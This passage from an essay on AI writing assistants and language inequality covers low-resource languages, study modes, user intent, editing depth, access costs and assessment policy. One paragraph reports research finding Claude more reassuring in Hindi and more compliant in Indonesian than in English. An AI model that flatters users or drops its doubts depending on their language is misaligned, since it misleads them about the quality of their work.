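These tests are weak evidence of how well a model would write Folake's letter, however. A model can pick the right answer to a question in Yoruba without writing any Yoruba, but a letter needs natural phrasing, correct tone marks and the right degree of politeness towards a landlord. The questions are also translations, so they mostly cover topics chosen by English-speaking examiners. Anthropic ran the test itself and let the models reason for as long as they could, which people on a free plan can't count on. Yoruba is also better served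 than most of the world's 7,000 or so languages, which have even less text online.

Exams written in the local language avoid translation problems. Microsoft reports that AI models' scores on Japanese professional exams rose from about 51% to over 90%. Japanese authorities set these exams, including the one for doctors, for Japanese candidates, so they cover local rules and practice as well as general knowledge. The figures come from studies of different exams, so some of the rise may reflect easier papers. Still, scores above 90% mean that someone who asks a technical question in Japanese has little reason to switch to English. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU multiple-choice test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese (87%) than in English (85%). These results are not grounds to expect the same for Yoruba, which has far less text online than Japanese.

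A chatbot's manner can vary by language even when its knowledge does not. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) describes Anthropic research which found that Claude is warm and reassuring in Hindi but more rigorous in English, where it challenges the user's assumptions. In Indonesian, it tends to do what the user asks without expressing doubts. These differences hardly matter for a routine letter, but a student who asks whether an essay's argument works may gain less from reassurance in Hindi than from criticism in English.

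Folake does have one advantage over people who use AI to write in a second language. She can tell at once when a sentence in a Yoruba draft sounds wrong, whereas Tuan may not notice a strange phrase in an English email.

### Large languages, small languages and some English

For educated people who speak a large language, such as Hindi or Japanese, quality is no longer much of an obstacle, and the extra cost of tokens is small. The main remaining obstacles are money and access, and better Hindi output would do little for someone without a reliable internet connection. According to Anthropic, India is among the countries that use Claude most in total, but its use per person is about a quarter of what would be expected from its population.

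People who speak a low-resource language and some English can choose which to use with an AI tool. Folake can ask in English if the Yoruba draft is poor, or mix the two languages, as the Korean pupils did with their tutor. People like her may gain the most from AI writing tools, because they often have to write in English for school or work and could seldom afford an editor. Anthropic (2026) reports that people use Claude for coursework most in the countries with the lowest GDP per head. In countries such as Nigeria, where schools teach in English, much of that coursework must be in a second language. But asking in English is less useful to people who can't easily follow the answer. Wallwork notes that they also hear about new tools later, because information about AI appears in English first.

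A farmer in Malawi who speaks only Chichewa is in a much worse position. Microsoft names Malawi as a country where people use AI less than its income and internet access would predict. Even a chatbot that writes perfect Chichewa won't help if the farmer can't read well. Speech might, but it costs far more than text. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for live conversation, before the cost of the model behind it, so five minutes costs at least $0.25. For that price, Luna could write more than 1,000 letters in English. Someone will have to pay for the farmer's service, and someone will first have to collect enough spoken and written Chichewa to train it. Misra and colleagues argue that no technical fix can make up for the missing data.

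These differences could widen the gaps within a country. If Folake can now write good English and the farmer's children still can't, the children may find it harder to compete for the same jobs, even though their own English is no worse than before.

### Whether people will need English less

Good tools in local languages clearly reduce the need to read English. A Japanese researcher who reads English slowly can ask for a Japanese summary of an English paper. Rakesh can get an explanation of his tenancy agreement, a lesson in statistics or help with a computer problem without knowing any English. The rise in use in Japan and South Korea suggests that many people prefer to work in their own language once the tools are good enough.

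The person who judges a text usually decides which language it has to be in. Better chatbots in Hindi or Yoruba do not change the language required by an international journal or a Nigerian physics exam. AI makes it easier for speakers of these languages to write in the required one. That may strengthen English's position, since an editor who receives fluent English from everyone has no reason to accept anything else. Native English speakers also have less reason to learn other languages.

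Churchill and Skiena noticed that tokenizers served languages such as Hindi, Bengali and Urdu badly for their number of speakers, and suggest that this is partly because speakers often post online in English to reach a larger audience. If AI makes it easier to write in English, even more of them may do so, leaving developers with less new text in these languages to train on. Automatic translation could have the opposite effect, because people lose fewer foreign readers by writing in Hindi if those readers can translate the article with one click. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.

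Whether AI writing tools reduce or deepen language inequality depends partly on who is expected to translate. At the moment it is nearly always the person with weaker English, who must then worry about translation errors, suspicion and whether to disclose using AI. An employer could instead accept applications in Hindi and translate them on arrival. Translating a letter the length of Rakesh's with GPT-6 Luna would cost about $0.0003, so cost is no longer a good reason to refuse.

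## Choices in deploying writing assistants

Companies that build AI writing assistants, and schools and employers that use them, decide in advance what the assistant does by default, how much of a text it changes and who gets it cheaply. Schools and employers also decide when people must write without it. Employers' language rules matter too, since a decision to accept application letters in Hindi affects every applicant.

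### Finishing the text or teaching

The best-known American chatbots now all have a teaching mode. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), it runs on system instructions, hidden text that steers the model to ask questions, give hints and set quizzes instead of simply answering. OpenAI expected some mistakes and inconsistent behaviour, and planned to train this way of teaching into its models later.

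In April 2025, Anthropic introduced a similar Learning mode for universities, which responds to a problem with questions such as "How would you approach this problem?" (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude for Education*, 2025). According to *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025), Google found that better prompts alone did not make a good learning tool, so it trained a family of models for teaching, LearnLM, and built their abilities into Gemini.

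Users, including pupils rushing to finish an essay, can generally leave these modes whenever they like. In ChatGPT, they delete the word "Study" from the message box, according to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, and the mode sometimes gives a direct answer even when it is on. Claude's users choose Learning from a menu of styles and can deactivate it at any time, TechBriefly (2025) reports. Students using Gemini's Guided Learning can also easily switch back to direct answers, McKay notes in *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race*.

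Schools and parents have some control over how students use ChatGPT. A university that buys ChatGPT Edu may be able to require study mode, which removes students' option to turn it off. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. It can redirect teenagers to study mode if they seem to be taking a shortcut with an assignment. Parents can also schedule study hours, but these don't affect existing conversations, so a pupil could presumably get around them by continuing an earlier chat.

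OpenAI tested study mode on more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. A randomly chosen control group used ordinary online resources, with AI summaries switched off. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students offered study mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, where technical problems reduced some students' study time, the difference could have been due to chance.

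The trial doesn't show whether study mode teaches better than ordinary ChatGPT, because no group used ordinary ChatGPT. A school needs that comparison before it makes study mode compulsory. The guarded tutor in Turkey remains better evidence on this point. It prevented a loss but didn't produce a gain.

Google's trial in Sierra Leone has the same limitation, but its chat logs show how pupils behaved. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that questions aimed at building skills rose from 68% in the first week to 90% in the last, while requests for solutions fell from 25% to 10%. Pupils may simply have learned that asking for solutions was pointless, because Gemini gave them directly in only about 2% of its messages, though Ghahramani takes the shift as proof that pupils wanted to understand. Teachers also wrote the opening prompts,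 so those don't show what pupils wanted.

Whether pupils use such a mode may matter more than how well it teaches. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils completed the intended 12 hours, which Google estimates raised their scores by 0.38 standard deviations. But the company says voluntary use of new learning tools usually stays around 5%. If 5% of a school's pupils completed the 12 hours by choice and nobody else gained anything, the school average would rise by about 0.02 standard deviations (0.05 × 0.38). An optional teaching mode is therefore unlikely to prevent losses like those in the Chinese county.

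Making guided questions the default for everyone would be a mistake, though. Jana needs to email a client and hasn't asked to be taught how to write. If the questions added three minutes to each of her 20 daily emails, she would lose an hour a day. Support agents also seem to have learned from finished suggestions, because understanding a suggestion helped them with the next customer.

This may work less well for beginners. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. They also cite a study by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar library did substantially worse on a test taken without AI.

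Jana's employer needs today's emails written, while Jana may need better English for an interview at another company. The employer has little reason to pay for a skill that helps her leave. At work, the assistant should finish the text and offer an optional explanation. In an English course, it makes more sense for the school to control the assistant's setting.

### Working out what the user wants

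Someone who types "fix my English" may want a corrected text or help improving their own English, and often doesn't say which. Developers publish guidance on how their models should handle such requests.

OpenAI updated its guidance, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Two of the Model Spec's five values are faithfulness to human intent, which means helping people pursue what matters to them, and human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how a model should use past conversations and memories to work out what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

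Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution. Under the version published in January 2026, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Claude is also meant to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. A person who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.

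The two companies' principles are compatible, but Anthropic's is easier to apply to a language learner. OpenAI's idea of agency can support either a correction, which respects the user's choice, or a lesson, which strengthens her ability to act for herself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers, which gives the model little guidance in difficult cases.

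Suppose a nurse and a nursing student both paste this sentence into a writing assistant and ask it to fix the English: "The patient refuses his tablets since Monday, and I gave him paracetamol before two hours."

| | Nurse finishing a report | Student with an English exam in three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| What she needs | An accurate report before her shift ends | To write such a sentence without help |
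| A good response | Correct the tense to "has refused", and ask whether "before two hours" means "two hours ago" | Mark both phrases without correcting them, let her try, then explain |
| Cost of treating her like the other | Her report is late, and she may give up on the tool | She gets a correct sentence but no practice |

The question about time matters because the nurse may have meant "before two o'clock". If the assistant guesses wrong, the next shift could give the patient another dose too early. The assistant should sometimes ask a question even when someone only wants the text finished.

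The assistant could tell the two women apart if the student had mentioned her exam in an earlier chat. But memories go out of date, and other clues are worse. An assistant that takes grammatical errors as a sign that someone wants lessons will try to teach foreign nurses, many of whom have used English at work for years and just want to finish writing and go home. Some people will also object to a chatbot searching their past conversations for reasons not to do as they ask.

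People or institutions should be able to say what help they want from a writing assistant. Under the Model Spec, companies that build applications on OpenAI's models can direct how the models behave, within OpenAI's limits. A hospital can tell its assistant to correct reports without changing clinical details, while a language school can tell its own to hold back corrections. In an ordinary chat with no other clues, the assistant can correct the sentence and offer to explain. A student can then ask for practice, and a nurse who needs only the correction can ignore the offer with little delay.

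Written principles also do not guarantee behaviour. A company that sells subscriptions gains little financially when a customer learns to manage without its product. It would therefore help if developers published how often their models teach rather than simply rewrite the text when a user has said they are learning.

### Editing lightly or rewriting

Even a user who only wants a finished text may not want the assistant to change all of it. Suppose Tuan writes to a client, "I am agree that the price is little high, but we can not to reduce it before March."

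A light edit gives "I agree that the price is a little high, but we cannot reduce it before March." A full rewrite might give "Thank you for your feedback. While we understand your concerns about pricing, we are unable to offer a reduction at this time." The rewrite sounds more professional, but it leaves out Tuan's agreement that the price is high and the March date, so the client won't know to ask again then. Tuan may miss both changes because he is reading in his second language and the new sentences look impressive.

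Showing each change is useful when the edit is light. Tuan would see "am" and "to" crossed out and might remember the corrections next time. A full rewrite changes almost every word, so he would learn little from seeing the changes marked. It would help him more to have the new version translated back into Vietnamese so he can check whether it still means what he intended.

The evidence on how much an assistant should write or change is mostly indirect. In the résumé trial, jobseekers got more work with a tool that only corrected errors. Japanese and American employees who were given a complete draft kept most of it, even when its style was foreign to them. Detectors also flagged many abstracts after an LLM had polished them, so a rewrite can lead to a student being accused of using AI, while correcting a few verbs probably would not.

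Access to a chatbot doesn't always make writing more uniform. Contractor and Reyes found that essays by students who were allowed to use AI were no more alike than essays by those who were not, even though a detector attributed 22 percentage points more of the first group's text to AI. One likely reason is that most users asked only for explanations, so they still chose their own wording.

The existing modes poorly serve people who want to keep their own words and understand their mistakes. An ordinary chatbot can rewrite a paragraph without explaining anything, and study mode isn't designed to give detailed feedback on writing, according to Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families. Users can get explanations if they know what to ask for. In Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*, a Google employee learning Spanish says Gemini explained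 her errors and made quizzes when she asked. But the Korean beginners who requested whole sentences often didn't know what to ask for.

Light editing can also leave a text that is correct but still sounds foreign, and some readers will think less of the writer for it. A jobseeker who knows this may sensibly want a full rewrite and care little about keeping her voice. Voice matters more in a personal essay, or in a message to someone who knows how she normally writes. A reasonable default is to correct only errors and offer a full rewrite as a separate option.

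### Who pays

Companies already give away much of what a learner needs. ChatGPT's free plan includes study mode, with the same message limits as ordinary chats. Guided Learning is also free, according to Tech & Learning's *Gemini's Guided Learning Mode From Google AI*. In 2025, Google offered students in some countries a free year of its better model.

Free offers help people who could never pay for an editor, and helping with a letter costs the company a fraction of a cent. But a free year may end just before a student's final thesis. By then she may have organised her work around the tool, which would make her more likely to become a paying customer.

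Institutions can buy access for everyone. Anthropic's agreement with Northeastern University in the United States covers 50,000 students and staff on 13 campuses. The London School of Economics says its own agreement is partly meant to provide equal access. With a campus licence, a student from a poor family no longer has to use a weaker model than her classmates. But students may still learn unequally from it, since stronger pupils gained more in both Nigeria and Sierra Leone.

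Estonia has begun public provision on a national scale. OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford researchers are studying nearly 20,000 students there, aged 16 to 18, over several months. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted that OpenAI had published no long-term results by March 2026. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August, it still cited only its "early evaluation" of tools like study mode. The Estonian programme is a good example of public provision, but it does not yet show that such provision works.

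The researchers are using a new set of measures that OpenAI developed with them. Some automatically score how students interact with the chatbot, including whether they persist with a difficult task. Others test memory, creativity and critical thinking. OpenAI argues that a single exam misses such effects. A Durham University blog post, *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, is sceptical of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works.

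Both have a point. An exam taken straight after a study session can't show whether a student gives up more easily three months later. But a chatbot company shouldn't be able to declare success just because students have better conversations with its chatbot. The new system can include exam scores, which should come first in any published results.

Estonia could also provide evidence on language inequality, because many people there speak Russian at home while schools are switching to teaching in Estonian. If the researchers report results by home language, and not only as an overall average, they could show whether pupils studying in a second language gain more or less than their classmates.

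Governments could also spend the money on teachers. The adult English classes in Massachusetts raised earnings substantially and had more people waiting than enrolled. Giving everyone a chatbot is easier than expanding classes to clear such a waiting list, and software companies naturally promote it, but it does not necessarily help people more.

Schools also need to know which AI tools are already switched on. Google turns on Gemini in Classroom, part of its software for schools, by default for users of all ages, according to its *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*. A school's administrator can turn it off for staff or students, but if nobody checks the setting, the school has in effect left the decision to Google.

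### What institutions should test

Banning AI from all assessed work would protect the value of unaided skill, but it would also bring back the full language penalty in subjects that aren't meant to test English. If AI were allowed everywhere, a student could pass an English course without learning much English, and her employer might not discover this until she had to speak with a customer by phone.

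Most courses could test writing both with and without the tool. Suppose Claire scores 80 without it and 85 with it, while Tuan scores 50 and 80. If a history department averages each student's two scores, Claire gets 82.5 and Tuan gets 65, so his English still puts him 17.5 points behind. The department could instead require a score of at least 45 on the unaided test and base the grade on the assisted essay. Both students would pass the test, and their grades would be 85 and 80.

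This works only if the pass mark reflects what students need. A history graduate must be able to follow a discussion and write an understandable paragraph, but an English teacher or air traffic controller needs much more. If the department sets the pass mark at 60 out of habit, Tuan fails despite doing good work in history.

In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students wrote a second essay on the same topic a week later without AI. A lecturer could do the same with one take-home essay and one short supervised task. The supervised task would show whether the student had learned anything from writing the essay, without the need for an AI detector.

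Seeing both results may also help students judge the tool. At the end of the experiment, students who had worked without AI overestimated how much it would have raised their test scores. Estimates by those who had used it were much closer to the measured effect.

Students may fairly object that nobody works without AI tools any more. A bookkeeper will have an AI assistant at work, so a test without one measures a situation she may rarely face. An employer can respond by giving candidates a realistic task with the tools the company provides. But a university's degree has to be credible to every employer, including those that ban chatbots or need people who can talk to clients. Students who struggle with English have the most to lose from unaided tests, but they would also suffer most if a degree no longer convinced employers that they had learned anything.

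An institution could also accept work in other languages for courses that don't teach English. Tuan could write his history essay in Vietnamese, and the department could have it translated at little cost. This would test his knowledge of history more directly than an English essay would, whether or not he used an AI tool to write it.

If a student writes an essay in Vietnamese and software translates it into English, a marker who can't read Vietnamese won't know whether a confused sentence is the student's or the software's. Letting the student check the translation before submitting it would help, since most people read a second language better than they write it. But relying on translation would also give the student less practice in English, which could matter more than a few marks if they want to work in an English-speaking office after university.

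For students like him, the alternative is to teach academic writing directly, with time set aside for it and a teacher who knows which mistakes matter. A chatbot can be part of such lessons. In the mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone, teachers introduced the aim, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs, led a class discussion and then summed up the main points. The teachers needed only five or six hours of training. A writing class would also need drafts written without the chatbot to show what students had learned.

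Teaching students to write in English is expensive and often takes class time from their subject. Departments may prefer to buy a licence for an AI writing tool and leave students to fix their own English. But a university that admits students with weak English, charges them fees and tests them in English has a strong obligation to teach them to write it.
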